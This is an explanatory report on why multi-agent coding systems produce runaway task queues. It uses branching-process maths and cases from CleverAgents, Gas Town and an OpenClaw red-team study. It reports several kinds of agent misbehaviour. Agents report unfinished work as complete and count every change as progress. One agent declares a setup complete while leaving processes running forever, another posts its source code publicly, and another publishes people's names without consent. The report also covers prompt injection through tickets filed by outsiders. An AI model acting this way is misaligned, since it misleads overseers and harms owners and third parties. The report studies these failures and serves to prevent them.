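Delegation normally divides a job into smaller ones, but an agent can also pass on all of it in slightly different words.

1. A product manager files a ticket, "Make the checkout reliable".
2. A planning agent decides that the job is too large for one agent. It files "Improve checkout reliability" and closes the first ticket as delegated.
3. Another planning agent picks up the new ticket, comes to the same conclusion and files "Ensure the checkout works dependably".

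When an agent delegates a job, it adds a new ticket to the queue. This can continue indefinitely if every agent that receives the job may delegate it and no rule requires the new ticket to be smaller than the old one. The series ends when one of the agents does some of the work.

CleverAgents deliberately passes on whole tasks in one place. Four of its agents only select a model and must forward the task to a worker without changing or summarising it. This is harmless because the chain is short and ends with an agent that does the job. An endless chain of ever-lower tickets is also unlikely, because the system's tickets have only three levels. A "Legendary" contains Epics, which contain ordinary issues, and workers divide an issue into a checklist instead of filing tickets below it.

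The more exposed point is the Epic, because several agents have instructions to look for gaps in it and create the missing tickets.

1. An agent compares an open Epic with the issues under it, finds an aspect that none of them covers, and files a new issue.
2. A worker completes the issue and closes it.
3. The Epic stays open because its goal is broad, for example that the checkout should handle errors gracefully.
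4. At the next comparison, an agent finds another aspect that no issue covers.

Each issue may be worthwhile, but the goal that the agents compare it with stays just as broad. The series of issues continues as long as a model can name something missing, and it branches if one comparison finds several gaps. An Epic with precise acceptance criteria would end the series.

Human Liaison is one of the agents that search for gaps. Its April instructions tell it to search every tenth cycle when people are active and every cycle when they are not, so it looks for additional work more often when people ask for less. It sleeps for two minutes between cycles and must never exit. CleverThis tells it to create tickets only for clear gaps that the product specification justifies, and to search for existing tickets and post a comment first. These are good rules, but they all depend on the model's judgement.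 The liaison's filter for its own account does not help here either, because it applies to new posts, while the search for approved tickets that need planning includes those that agents filed.

In the later specification, an agent called Grooming Supervisor tidies the tracker every five minutes and looks for incomplete Epics. If all the issues under an Epic are closed but the Epic is still open, the agent either flags it for closure or creates more issues. Another agent periodically compares the code with the product specification, even if nothing has changed, and must make at least one proposal per scan, so it will keep adding tickets as long as it runs. But a person has to approve the proposals before an agent acts on them, so unapproved proposals would pile up without starting any work.

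CleverThis clearly anticipated that discovered work could grow uncontrollably. New non-critical tickets go to the backlog without a milestone (a release target), so they can't delay a release that is nearly ready. However, once Project Owner approves a ticket, Grooming Supervisor assigns it a milestone if it lacks one, which could undo this protection. The system also raises an alert when agents create tickets more than twice as fast as they close them, but the alert does not stop anything.

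The rule for ending the whole process is ambiguous. In one passage, the agent in charge continues until the user stops it, even if the product is complete. In others, it exits once a separate agent has verified that the product is complete, and that verification fails if any approved ticket or pull request is still open. Under the second rule, agents that keep filing and approving tickets for each other would postpone the system's only automatic exit.

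### Agents file the same finding again

An agent that starts each run with no memory of earlier ones has to search the tracker to learn what they reported. If its search is too narrow, it can miss a rejected ticket and file it again.

1. A worker finds that the checkout tests are slow and files a ticket.
2. Project Owner decides that the problem is not worth fixing and closes the ticket.
3. A new worker examines the same tests. It searches the open tickets, finds nothing about slow tests and files the problem again.

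This is a cycle. If the earlier ticket is still open but the worker misses it because it is worded differently, the result is branching instead, with one finding leading to several tickets that each receive a worker. Both patterns continue only while the fault remains visible and the search keeps missing the earlier report. Fixing the fault ends the loop, so duplication lasts longest for problems that a team has decided not to fix.

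Duplication is the only mechanism in the specification that is based on reported experience. CleverThis describes it as the number one problem with the agent that reviews the testing infrastructure, which had created at least 48 issues "with massive duplication". Nothing indicates that these issues formed a task loop, and the number of distinct findings among them is unknown. The agent must now search by keyword, look in related areas, include closed tickets and describe the search in the new ticket. If it is still unsure whether the issue is a duplicate, it must not file. Of these checks, including closed tickets is the one that would break the cycle above.

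Some of the duplication comes from deliberate redundancy. Four kinds of agent look for bugs in CleverAgents: one reads the code, one tests the product against its specification, one reviews pull requests and one is Architecture Guard. If one fails, the others may still catch the bug. When they all work, the same bug can appear in four reports with different wording, because each agent finds it in a different way.

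Duplicate tickets can also lead to more duplicates. Forgejo returns at most 50 items per page, and an agent that reads only the first page will conclude that it has seen the whole list. Every duplicate pushes other tickets off that page, so the agent is more likely to create them again. For this reason, CleverThis requires agents to read every page.

### Loops that outsiders set off

The first ticket in any of these sequences could come from outside the team. Anyone can file an issue on a public tracker, and agents also read documents, error logs and code comments that strangers may have written. An outsider might start a loop by accident, with a broad request that a planning agent turns into dozens of tickets. An attacker might start one deliberately through prompt injection, by including text that an agent mistakes for an instruction to create more tasks. In either case, the outsider writes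 one ticket and the team is left with all the work that follows. Human Liaison's April instructions let it approve well-formed, actionable tickets from people without distinguishing colleagues from strangers. The later specification denies the autonomous agents internet access, which keeps out hostile web pages, but hostile tickets can still reach them. An outsider's text cannot keep a loop going by itself, since the agents must still respond to one another's output. But once an agent has rewritten the request as its own ticket, the next agent may have no way to tell that the request came from a stranger.

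## When does the queue grow without limit?

The loops in the coupon shop continue only while agents find something new to file. Whether one request leads to three tasks or three thousand depends mainly on the mean offspring, m, which is the average number of new tasks that one task creates. Mathematicians call this kind of process a branching process. According to lecture notes from Durham University, the theory began with the question of how likely a family name was to die out, and it also describes nuclear chain reactions.

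### Below one, every chain ends

A branching process starts with one ancestor, which has a random number of children. Each child has a random number of children of its own. In an issue tracker, the ancestor is a person's request, and the children are the tasks that agents create while working on it. The simplest version assumes that every task has the same chances of creating no tasks, one task, two tasks and so on, and that the number one task creates does not affect the number another creates.

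On average, a request leads to m tasks in the next generation, m² in the generation after that, and so on. If m is below 1, the generations shrink toward zero and the chain is certain to end. Its average total, counting the request itself, is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m).

*Branching Processes* (Balister, 2006), an introduction to the theory, shows that the chain lasts at most that same number of generations on average.

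The total number of tasks rises steeply as m approaches 1. A request leads to two tasks if m is 0.5, five if it is 0.8, ten if it is 0.9 and a hundred if it is 0.99. If a new prompt makes a reviewing agent slightly stricter and m rises from 0.5 to 0.58, the team will barely notice, but the same increase from 0.9 to 0.98 multiplies the work by five.

Chains also vary widely in length around the average. Suppose each fix in the shop has a 40% chance of leading to two new tickets and otherwise leads to none, so m is 0.8. Six requests in ten then end with the first fix, but the average is still five tasks because a few chains are very long (the standard deviation is about 11). Someone who watched only a handful of requests could easily conclude that the agents hardly ever create extra work. In *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, Wang (2026) applies branching processes to agents that start other agents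 and warns that an actual tree may be much larger than the expected one.

### At one and above

If m is exactly 1, every generation averages one task. The chain eventually ends if some tasks have no children, but the average total number of tasks is infinite. In an example from Durham University, half of all tasks have no children, a quarter have one, an eighth have two, and so on. The chance that a chain is still going after 100 generations is one in 101. The chains that last that long have an average of 101 tasks in that generation, which keeps the overall average at one.

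There is an exception if every task creates exactly one successor, because each generation then has one task and the chain never ends. Balister sets this case aside as trivial, but it matters for issue trackers, where a reviewing agent that always asks for one more improvement produces such a chain. BabyAGI's prompt of May 2023, which always demanded new tasks, could lead to the same result. If the reviewing agent is satisfied and files nothing even 2% of the time, m is 0.98 and the chain averages 50 tasks.

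Above 1, a chain may grow forever, but it may also die out early. Suppose the chance that a fix in the shop leads to two tickets rises from 40% to 60%, so m is 1.2. Let q be the probability that a chain eventually ends. It ends if the first fix leads to nothing, or if it leads to two tickets and both of their chains end, so

q = 0.4 + 0.6q².

The smallest solution is q = 2/3, so the chain of tasks from a single request has a two-in-three chance of ending normally and a one-in-three chance of growing without limit. A trial with three requests would show no runaway chain about 30% of the time. With ten requests, that chance is below 2%.

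### Three agents that each start three more

GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*, part of the documentation for the workflow software behind Peli's Agent Factory, gives an example of exponential growth. A workflow starts three agents, and each of them starts three more. Here m is 3, and the growth has no chance of ending early.

If every task has b children and the tree stops after d generations, the total number of tasks is (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1). With three children and five generations, that is 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 tasks. Two thirds of them are in the last generation, so stopping one generation earlier would leave 121. Ten generations would give 88,573.

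How quickly this happens depends on how many agents can run at once. GitHub's system limits each agent run to 20 minutes by default. Without waiting, the agents could finish all 364 tasks in about two hours. But GitHub allows only one agent job at a time for each AI engine, so with a single engine the same tasks could take up to five days.

By default, a workflow run may also assign only one agent and start only one other workflow, which GitHub says "ensures linear progression". Allowing one successor per run prevents branching, but the chain can still be endless if every run starts another. The limits also apply to each operation separately, so a workflow with permission for both could have two successors. Teams can raise the limits, and the documentation's example allows three agents.

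### Filing a task and starting it

A ticket that no agent starts creates no further tickets, so an approval gate can keep the chain under control even if agents file many tickets. Wang draws a similar distinction for agents that explore a problem through helpers. Most helpers work in a sandbox, where outside controls prevent them from causing serious harm, and only some receive authority to do something irreversible, such as deploying code. This risk depends on the average number of helpers per agent multiplied by the probability that a helper receives that authority.

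Suppose the shop's agents file three follow-up tickets for every task they complete, and a product manager approves one in four. Each task then leads to an average of 0.75 new tasks that agents start, so a request leads to about four tasks in all. It also leaves about nine unapproved suggestions in the backlog, which is untidy but does little harm. If the product manager gets busy and starts approving two in five, m rises to 1.2. The product manager still reviews every ticket but no longer rejects enough of them to keep m below 1.

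Wang also calculates what the threshold means for safety, assuming that each agent with authority has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, and passes its authority on to either two helpers or none. If agents average 0.8 helpers each, the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the tree is about 0.5%. At an average of 1 it is about 4.5%, and at 1.2 it is at least a third. Making each agent more reliable would not bring it below a third, because even a very rare failure has endless opportunities to occur in a tree that grows forever.

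### Two loops that are harmless apart

So far, all tasks have had the same m. In practice, a review and a coding task have different consequences, and each needs its own averages. Suppose that in the shop:

| | New coding tasks | New reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Each coding task creates | 0.5 | 1 |
| Each review creates | 0.6 | 0 |

The 0.5 stands for follow-up tickets the coding agent files about other problems it notices, and the 0.6 for changes the reviewing agent requests.

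Each of the two loops would die out without the other. If the coding agent filed no follow-ups, each coding task would lead to an average of 0.6 more through its review, and a request would lead to 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 coding tasks. If the reviews never led to new work, each coding task would lead to an average of 0.5 more, and a request would lead to two coding tasks. With both loops running, each coding task leads to an average of 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 more, and the queue can grow without limit. If one team maintains the coding agent and another maintains the reviewing agent, each could test its own loop and honestly report that it is safe.

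Adding up the loops by hand becomes difficult with more kinds of task. The general method is to write the averages as a matrix, as in the table, and find its largest eigenvalue. This is the factor by which the queue grows from one generation to the next once the mix of tasks has settled. The queue dies out if this factor is below 1 and can grow forever if it is above 1. This result is standard. *Computing the final epidemic size distributions of a multi-type Galton--Watson process* (2026) cites Harris's textbook for the theory, and *Phase transition for the frog model on biregular trees* (2018) cites Athreya and Ney's.

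The largest eigenvalue of the shop's matrix is about 1.06. It differs from 1.1 because the matrix counts a review as a separate generation, so a coding task that comes from a review is two generations away from the original. The two numbers are always on the same side of 1.

The shop doesn't have to eliminate either loop. If it cuts the follow-ups from 0.5 to 0.3, each coding task leads to 0.9 more, and a request leads to ten coding tasks and ten reviews. The largest eigenvalue falls to 0.94. Better code would work equally well if it reduced the coding tasks per review from 0.6 to 0.4.

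Engineers used this mathematics for human teams long before coding agents existed. Smith and Eppinger (1995), in *Identifying Controlling Features of Engineering Design Iteration*, applied it to brake system design at General Motors. Each entry in their matrix is the amount of rework that one unit of work on a design task causes in another. If the largest eigenvalue is above 1, a unit of work on some task eventually creates more than one further unit of work on that same task. They considered this unlikely where designers collaborate, because people willing to compromise can usually agree on a solution. Two agents with fixed and conflicting instructions may be unable to compromise.

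Smith and Eppinger also give a quick check that needs no eigenvalues. The process is sure to converge if every row of the matrix adds up to less than 1, or if every column does. A process that fails this check may still converge. For example, after the shop cuts its follow-ups to 0.3, the queue is stable even though the coding row still adds up to 1.3 and the review column to exactly 1.

A team can also calculate the total work directly by inverting a matrix, but *Advanced Numerical DSM techniques* points out that the total exists only if the largest eigenvalue is below 1. A spreadsheet will return an answer even when it isn't. For the shop's original figures, that answer is minus ten coding tasks per request.

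Keeping the largest eigenvalue below 1 may not be enough to finish the work on time. In *Information hiding in product development*, Yassine, Joglekar and colleagues (2003) studied the design of a car's interior, where engineers and stylists kept creating new problems for each other. The largest eigenvalue was 0.9943, so the slowest part of the work would take about 120 weeks to shrink by half, while the industrial design phase normally lasted about 52 weeks. The matrix came from a survey in which staff rated the links between components as strong, medium, weak or absent, so the true value could easily have been above 1, though that would have made little difference to a project with a deadline.

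### When the team falls behind

A queue can also grow without limit when m is below 1, if tasks arrive faster than the team can complete them. Queueing theory models this with networks in which a finished job can return for more work. The best-known are Jackson networks. In a stable network, the total arrival rate is the rate of new jobs plus the rate of returning jobs.

Suppose people file ten requests a day and each task creates an average of m = 0.8 new tasks. The total number of tasks per day, a, satisfies a = 10 + 0.8a, so a = 50. A team whose agents and reviewers can handle only 40 tasks a day will fall behind, even though every chain would end if the team could complete its tasks.

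This is more serious than it looks in the tracker. The team completes 40 tasks a day, and these create 32 new ones. With the ten requests, 42 tasks arrive and 40 leave, so the queue grows by only two tickets a day. But each waiting ticket leads to an average of five tasks, including itself, so the remaining work grows by ten tasks a day. After 100 days, the queue has 200 extra tickets, which represent 1,000 tasks, or 25 days of work even if no more requests come in.

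The team could increase its capacity beyond 50 tasks a day, with some room for busy periods, or it could reduce m. If m is 0.7, ten requests a day lead to only 33 tasks, which the team can already handle.

If m, the average number of new tasks created per completed task, is above 1, extra capacity makes the queue grow faster. With m at 1.1, a team that completes 40 tasks a day creates 44, a net increase of four, and a team that completes 60 creates 66, a net increase of six. One way to tell whether m is above or below 1 is to pause human requests for a while. If the team completes 40 tasks a day, the queue would then shrink by eight tasks a day with m at 0.8, but grow by four with m at 1.1.

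Limited capacity can also make runaway growth linear instead of exponential. The number of tasks grows exponentially only if agents start new tickets about as fast as they arrive. If the team completes a fixed 40 tasks a day, with an m of 1.1 and ten daily requests, the queue grows by 14 tickets a day. Linear growth in open tickets therefore doesn't rule out a self-sustaining queue.

### Where real queues differ

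The formulas assume that tasks are independent and that the averages stay the same. Smith and Eppinger also made the second assumption, and admitted that it was mathematically convenient but harder to defend empirically. Neither assumption holds in real queues, which sometimes helps the team.

A product has a limited number of real bugs. If agents file tickets only for those, m should fall as they fix them. The Durham University notes cover averages that change between generations. The expected size of a generation is then the product of all the averages up to that point. If m starts at 1.5 and falls by a fifth each generation, the chain grows for two generations and then shrinks, for a total of about nine tasks. An alarm that went off whenever m exceeded 1 would be premature here. But this relies on the bugs running out, and possible improvements to a code base may never run out.

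Duplicates make tasks depend on one another. If a second agent finds a bug that has already been filed and checks the tracker, it will file nothing, so m falls as the tracker fills up. If it doesn't check, it will file the bug again, and both tickets will count as offspring even though there is only one fault to fix. Fixing that fault may end both chains.

Congestion has the opposite effect, because when more changes are waiting, more of them conflict, and each conflict can create another task. The monitoring agent in CleverAgents also adds tasks when it files diagnostic tickets about late supervisors. If m is 0.8 while the queue is short and 1.1 once it has more than 200 tickets, the queue can be stable for months until a busy week pushes it past 200. It may then keep growing after the rush has ended. A single m cannot describe such a process. *Criterion of unlimited growth of critical multidimensional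 stochastic models* (2015) deals with processes of this kind, in which the averages depend on the current population.

Agents also tend to change together. If they all use the same language model, an update to it can raise m for every task at once. Wang gives the example of a defect that all agents share. The overall risk of a catastrophe is then at least the probability of that defect, however small the agents' independent risks are.

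Even averaging m over time can mislead. Suppose m alternates between 1.8 and 0.4 from one generation to the next, perhaps because the team switches between two sets of instructions. The queue shrinks by 28% every two generations, because 1.8 × 0.4 is 0.72, even though the ordinary average of 1.1 suggests growth. *Multi-type Galton-Watson processes in dynamical environments* (2026) covers changing averages together with several kinds of task, a combination that is probably closer to a real tracker than the examples above.

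### Estimating m from a tracker

The most direct way to measure m is to take all the tasks that agents completed in a certain month, count the new tasks that agents started as a result, and divide the second number by the first. If 200 completed tasks led to 160 new ones, m is 0.8. The result will be too low if the team counts before the follow-ups have had time to appear. The team also needs a record of which task led to which, and Symphony's ticket record, for example, has no field for this. The count also has to cover the whole path from one task to the next, whereas Documentation Noob Tester's 21 issues from 62 discussions cover only one step.

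If the lineage is missing, a team can estimate m from the share of tasks that people requested. In a steady queue with m below 1, this share is 1 − m. If people requested 10 of the 50 tasks in a day, the share is 20% and m is 0.8.

Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate R for measles. *Documentation of Measles Elimination in Iran* defines R as the average number of secondary cases that result from one infectious case. Cases from abroad correspond to human requests, and local infections correspond to follow-up tasks. In *Monitoring progress towards the elimination of measles in Iran*, 21% of cases between 2014 and 2016 were imported, which gives an R of 0.79. A separate estimate from the sizes of the outbreaks gave a similar figure, 0.83. Even with data on 153 outbreaks, the 95% confidence interval for the first estimate ran from 0.68 to 0.97. In a tracker, an R of 0.68 would mean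 about three tasks per request, and an R of 0.97 would mean about 33.

An m estimated from the share can never exceed 1, which is a more serious weakness for this purpose. In the team that completes 40 tasks a day, an m of 1.1 would produce 44 follow-ups alongside the ten requests. People would have requested 19% of the new tasks, so the method would put m at only 0.81. Agents that work through a user's account lower the estimate further because their tickets look like human requests.

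Chain sizes can mislead a team in the same way if it counts only finished chains and leaves out those still growing. If finished chains average five tasks, solving 1/(1 − m) = 5 gives an apparent m of 0.8. But m is 1.2 in the shop where each fix has a 60% chance of leading to two tickets, and it follows from a result in the Durham University notes that the chains that end there look exactly like those of a shop where the chance is 40% and m is 0.8. The team can tell the two shops apart only by looking at the unfinished chains.

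Software managers have an older measure that resembles m. AYE Conference's *FaultFeedbackRatio*, a discussion page from 2005, defines it as the fraction of fixes that require more work. This ratio can't exceed 1 either, because a fix that causes three new problems counts only once. Jim Bullock, who was then running engineering at a software company, wrote on the page that his team's first attempts at a fix had at one time each caused more than one unwanted side effect. Human teams can therefore have a mean offspring above 1 too.

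Bullock also found that the ratio varied greatly depending on what the team counted as a fault and where in the process it measured. Similarly, m will vary depending on whether a team counts review comments, tickets or pull requests. Bullock preferred to watch the trend, which also works for m if the team keeps its definition the same. A rise from 0.7 to 0.9 over two months is worth investigating even if neither figure is exact, because it triples the work that each request creates.

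## Why do agents keep finding more to do?

The average number of further tasks that a task leads to depends on both the language model and the program around the agents. The model's output determines whether an agent creates a new ticket, and the program's triggers and queues determine whether that ticket starts another agent. Even with many triggers, activity would soon stop if the agents usually concluded that nothing more needed doing.

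A researcher can learn how much the model contributes by changing either the model or the program while keeping the other fixed. There is a little evidence of both kinds, but hardly any comes from agents that share an issue tracker.

### Instructions that reward findings

When an agent is told to look for problems, finding some is the most visible way to follow the instruction. In the CleverAgents design, one agent must make at least one proposal per scan. Even without such a quota, a report that lists no problems is easy to mistake for careless work.

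Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, describe an agent that ran for 61 cycles over six weeks in a real deployment. The agent judged its own cycles by a standard that rewarded new analysis. Every cycle it evaluated passed, while the results the work was supposed to improve stagnated. Its behaviour reversed once a separate process judged the cycles by those results instead. This was a single deployment with no comparison, and they use it only to motivate a controlled experiment.

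In the experiment, an agent edited the sign-up pages of a web app to increase sign-ups. A simulator then calculated how many members of a fixed group of artificial users would sign up, based on features such as the number of steps and the length of the text. The agent, which could not access the simulator, described its change as an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them.

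Park and Choi kept the agent the same and varied who decided whether to keep a change. When the agent itself decided, the program kept everything, and later changes undid 19% of the best result the agent had reached. Having a stronger model judge the changes did not solve the problem, although it read the files and the changes and had instructions to reject by default and a warning that decorative additions could put users off. Of the changes this judge accepted, 44% made things worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On another task, where the files showed whether a change had succeeded, the same judge accepted no false progress.

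This is a pilot with one agent and simulated users, and a program scheduled the cycles, so the agent did not create its own tasks. But the result is relevant to the coupon shop. A reviewing agent there can confirm from the code that a coupon now works, but not that a clearer function name was worth a ticket. If the agents count every change as an improvement, their own reports never give them a reason to stop.

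### No reliable sense of being finished

Many agent programs rely on the model to signal that a task is complete. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested whether models can report their progress correctly at every stage of a task. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer, for example with a faulty phone connection. The agent had to end every message to the customer with one of four tags, which meant that it still needed information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had completed the task. To determine the correct tag for a message, the researchers replayed the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment and checked its state.

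Of the eleven models that ran the full set of telecom tasks, four usually left out the tag. The others showed two quite different patterns, as these shares of correct reports illustrate:

| Model | Before acting | Partway through | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 91–99% | 6–12% | 87–89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 42% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 48% |

(The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra disregard a formatting error that the strict scoring counted against them.)

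The older models lost track of their progress in the middle of the task. When they were wrong, they usually reported a stage they had already passed, but sometimes declared the task complete too early. GPT-6 Astra reported its progress almost perfectly until the task was done, then described it as unfinished about half the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 showed the same pattern, and the three models were right at only 48–64% of the checkpoints after completion.

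This may be reasonable. Some tasks ended with a transfer to a human colleague, and a transferred problem is arguably not yet solved. On the other tasks, these models nearly always reported unfinished work until the customer indicated that the problem was gone, as a careful employee might. But an unattended queue may have no customer to confirm anything, so an agent that waits for confirmation could keep treating finished work as open.

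How much work this wastes depends on what the program does with the report. Suppose a dispatcher starts a new session whenever an agent reports unfinished work, and each report on a finished task has a 48% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the dispatcher needs about two sessions on average to get a correct report, which is wasteful but not a loop. If the missing confirmation causes the same error every time, the dispatcher could keep starting sessions until something else stops it.

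Wang and colleagues also built their own test, StageIF, with 12 scripted scenarios in which they could require a report at any point. In the main comparison, six of the seven models reported correctly 29 to 89 percentage points less often before the end of the task than at the end. The models often left out the report or simply called the next tool without having misjudged the stage, and telling them the true stage closed little of the gap. Once a task had been finished and reported, the models should have said nothing, but most reported it again in 90–100% of cases. If every message starts another agent, an unnecessary final report could be enough to keep two agents busy.

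Agents can also make the opposite error and report unfinished work as complete. When the researchers took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, these false reports rose from 6% to 64%. The planning agents in the coupon shop could fail the same way, each closing its ticket as delegated while the checkout stays as unreliable as before.

### What earlier studies of failed runs add

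Researchers had noticed the problem in older systems. Cemri, Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley (2025) developed MAST, a taxonomy of the ways multi-agent systems fail, and applied it to 1,642 traces (records of runs), mostly with models of the GPT-4o generation. Repeated steps made up 15.7% of the failures, and failure to recognise a stopping condition made up another 12.4%. Stopping too early accounted for only 6.2%. These percentages are shares of the recorded failures, not of the runs.

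Later work makes the figure for repeated steps look less alarming. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to agents that carry out investigations and again found that repetition was the most common failure. It counted 86 instances with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 36 with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, so the model evidently matters. But Gemini repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and only 59% of its failed ones, so some repetition is probably just part of how an agent explores a problem.

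Sometimes the program around the model, rather than the model itself, misses a stopping condition. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which classifies bug reports from open-source projects, distinguishes loops that have no valid stopping condition from cases where the condition is met but the program continues. In one case of the second kind, a user of Microsoft's AutoGen complained that ending the conversation on the receiving agent's side did not end the program, a problem that a better model would not have fixed.

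It can be hard to tell which kind of failure a run contains. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, used several language models to judge the same failures, and the judges could disagree about the details of what had gone wrong. It also found that each model had its own typical failures, though the system's design shaped these too.

### Conversations that neither agent ends

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes agents under conditions closer to everyday use. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to confuse, exploit or break a group of agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal assistant. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with email, long-term memory, a Discord chat account and unrestricted access to the command line.

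The experiments on loops began with a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one of them down. It turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages to write more. The researchers then tried to create a real loop with two agents, Ash and Flux, which both used the model Kimi K2.5.

In one successful attempt, a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. Their conversation continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units in which providers measure text. During that time, without being asked, they designed a protocol for coordinating agents and wrote it up as a reusable skill. Flux also scheduled a recurring job, with no end date, to check for new messages from Ash.

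The bill was small because the agents used only 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, over more than a week. The instruction to ask a follow-up question explains most of the persistence, since two agents that both follow it will never end the conversation. It doesn't explain the protocol, though. The agents turned an open-ended chat into a project with its own goals, and agents might begin to fill an issue tracker in the same way.

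In another attempt, a researcher had Ash contact Flux to compare notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash correctly diagnosed the confusion but did not intervene. After about six minutes, Flux worked out what had happened without help and ended the conversation.

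Politeness can keep an exchange going even after an agent has said it wants to stop. An agent called Ash had published the names of six researchers without their consent, and one of them demanded ever larger amends until Ash agreed to leave the server. Ash then declared "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, but the program running it gave it a new turn for every message, and it replied courteously whenever someone new addressed it. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash had no way to mute incoming messages or halt its own processing, so even a model with perfect judgement would have failed.

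Requests for clarification can have the same effect. The agents in this study readily asked their owners for detailed instructions, and Ash did so even when it had been told to act independently. This is usually a good habit, and with a human owner the work pauses until the person answers. If the "owner" is another agent, the question becomes that agent's next task, and its answer may raise another question.

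### Filing a task costs the agent nothing

An agent can write a ticket in seconds, and its run usually ends before anyone deals with the consequences. A person has to spend a few minutes writing one, and she may later have to explain to a colleague why it was necessary or do the work herself.

A researcher asked the agent Ash to keep writing the time of its last check into a file while also monitoring that file for signs of neglect. The request was a trap, since every check would change the file. Ash avoided an endless conversation by writing two small scripts, one to update the file and one to watch it. It then announced "Setup Complete!" and considered the job done, though both scripts ran forever.

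The researcher then asked what would happen with ten such files. Ash correctly predicted that they would waste resources and leave processes that would be hard to stop later. But it did not stop the two processes already running, and it offered to build a version that could handle more files. A model that can describe a problem will not necessarily act to prevent it, at least when the problem affects someone else.

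In a separate test, a researcher asked two other agents, both running on Claude Opus 4.6, to remember all their conversations with her. They kept a file that grew with every exchange. She also sent ten emails with attachments of about ten megabytes each, after which the owner's mail server stopped working. The agents never warned the owner about the storage they were using.

These cases fit the idea that agents create too much work because they give up nothing by doing so, but the agents may instead have followed their instructions too literally. A better test would limit the number of tickets agents can file, or make them rank each new ticket against those already waiting, and count how many they still file.

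The same study also contains good evidence that agents don't inherently look for more work. When a researcher asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, Ash waited about three minutes, concluded that the files were stable and stopped. OpenClaw also prompted each agent every half hour to check whether anything needed attention, and gave it a standard reply for when nothing did. The agents could have used these check-ins to set themselves new tasks, but they very rarely did so without explicit instructions. Bugs in the scheduler may explain part of this, although Shapira and colleagues saw no increase in initiative after an update fixed some of them. BabyAGI's early prompt, by contrast, required new tasks and gave the model no option to reply that none were needed.

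### Gas Town, a system that built itself

Gas Town, an open-source system by the developer Steve Yegge, runs many coding agents at once. Its model changed while the program stayed in use, so it provides the most direct evidence available of how the model affects a real task queue.

Gas Town's documentation describes several kinds of agents. A Mayor coordinates the whole system, and a Deacon supervises it in the background, with helpers called Dogs for maintenance. Each project, or "rig", has a Witness to look after its workers and a Refinery to merge their changes. These workers, called polecats, each get their own copy of the code for the duration of a job. Users can also manage longer-lived workers, called the Crew.

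The agents take their work from Beads, an issue tracker that Yegge built for agents. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, Yegge explained that its more than 100 commands were never meant for people. He watched which commands agents tried to use and added the missing ones until nearly every guess worked.

Gas Town is designed to keep work moving. Its *Polecat Lifecycle and Patrol Coordination* (2026) says that a program checks every three minutes for agents whose session has died while they still had a task, and the system restarts them. The document describes this as a guarantee that the task will eventually be complete, but restarting an agent guarantees only another attempt. The document also explicitly puts finishing work ahead of avoiding duplicates, and Yegge warned at the launch that some bugs would get fixed two or three times.

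The design includes a stopping rule. If a session crashes three times on the same step, the Witness stops restarting it, files a bug and notifies the Mayor. But the rule doesn't stop an agent that keeps finding more things to improve without crashing, and the bug report is itself another task. A polecat wrote the design document as a task in Beads, so Gas Town's agents were also working on the rules that govern them.

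Yegge told Software Engineering Daily (2026) that Claude Opus 4.5 got Gas Town launched. In *The Shape of Things to Come* (August 2026, quoted in Willison, 2026), he described how the project ended. He had meant Gas Town to be reusable but only ever used it to build itself. He said it worked brilliantly up to Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.7 brought what he called the "just two more things" tic. The model was never ready for real work because it always had something else to change about Gas Town first. Gas Town had other problems too, but Yegge considered this persistent habit the final straw.

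If this account is right, the model turned a useful system into a task loop that never converged. But the account rests on one developer's report, and Yegge gives no counts of tickets or sessions before and after the change.

There are other possible explanations for what he saw. A system that works only on itself has no outside customer to declare it finished, so a model inclined to look for improvements would always find some. Yegge had also fitted Beads closely to the habits of earlier models, and it may have suited a new model with different habits less well. He was also already moving to a successor. *Welcome to Gas City* (Yegge, 2026) introduced it in April, and according to a later note, he had moved all his work there by May. If the successor ran on the same models without the same trouble, the program must have mattered more than his account suggests.

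### Faults in Gas Town's supervisor

Gas Town also had loops that no model could be expected to fix alone. In version 1.2.0, the text that starts the Deacon tells it to assign the regular patrol, a round of health checks, to itself. A user reported that this command fails on a fresh start, with the following result:

1. The Deacon sends the patrol to one of the projects instead.
2. Gas Town creates a new polecat to carry it out.
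3. The polecat cannot submit the patrol report, because the program does not accept one from a polecat.
4. The polecat files a bug and finishes. At the next patrol, the sequence starts again.

Each round uses up a worker, and the Deacon never performs its own patrol. The polecat behaves sensibly in reporting the obstacle it met. The Deacon is partly at fault, because a more cautious agent might have stopped when its command failed. But the broken command is the cause, so the loop would continue even if the polecat ran on a perfect model.

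The supervisor had other faults that, like this one, had nothing to do with a model's tendency to look for improvements. The design document mentions a "Deacon murder spree", in which the system mistook thinking agents for stuck ones. The developers responded with longer time limits, such as 30 minutes without output before a session counts as hung. Gas Town's release notes, *gastownhall/gastown v1.2.1*, list a further fix that stops the Deacon from batching patrol cycles.

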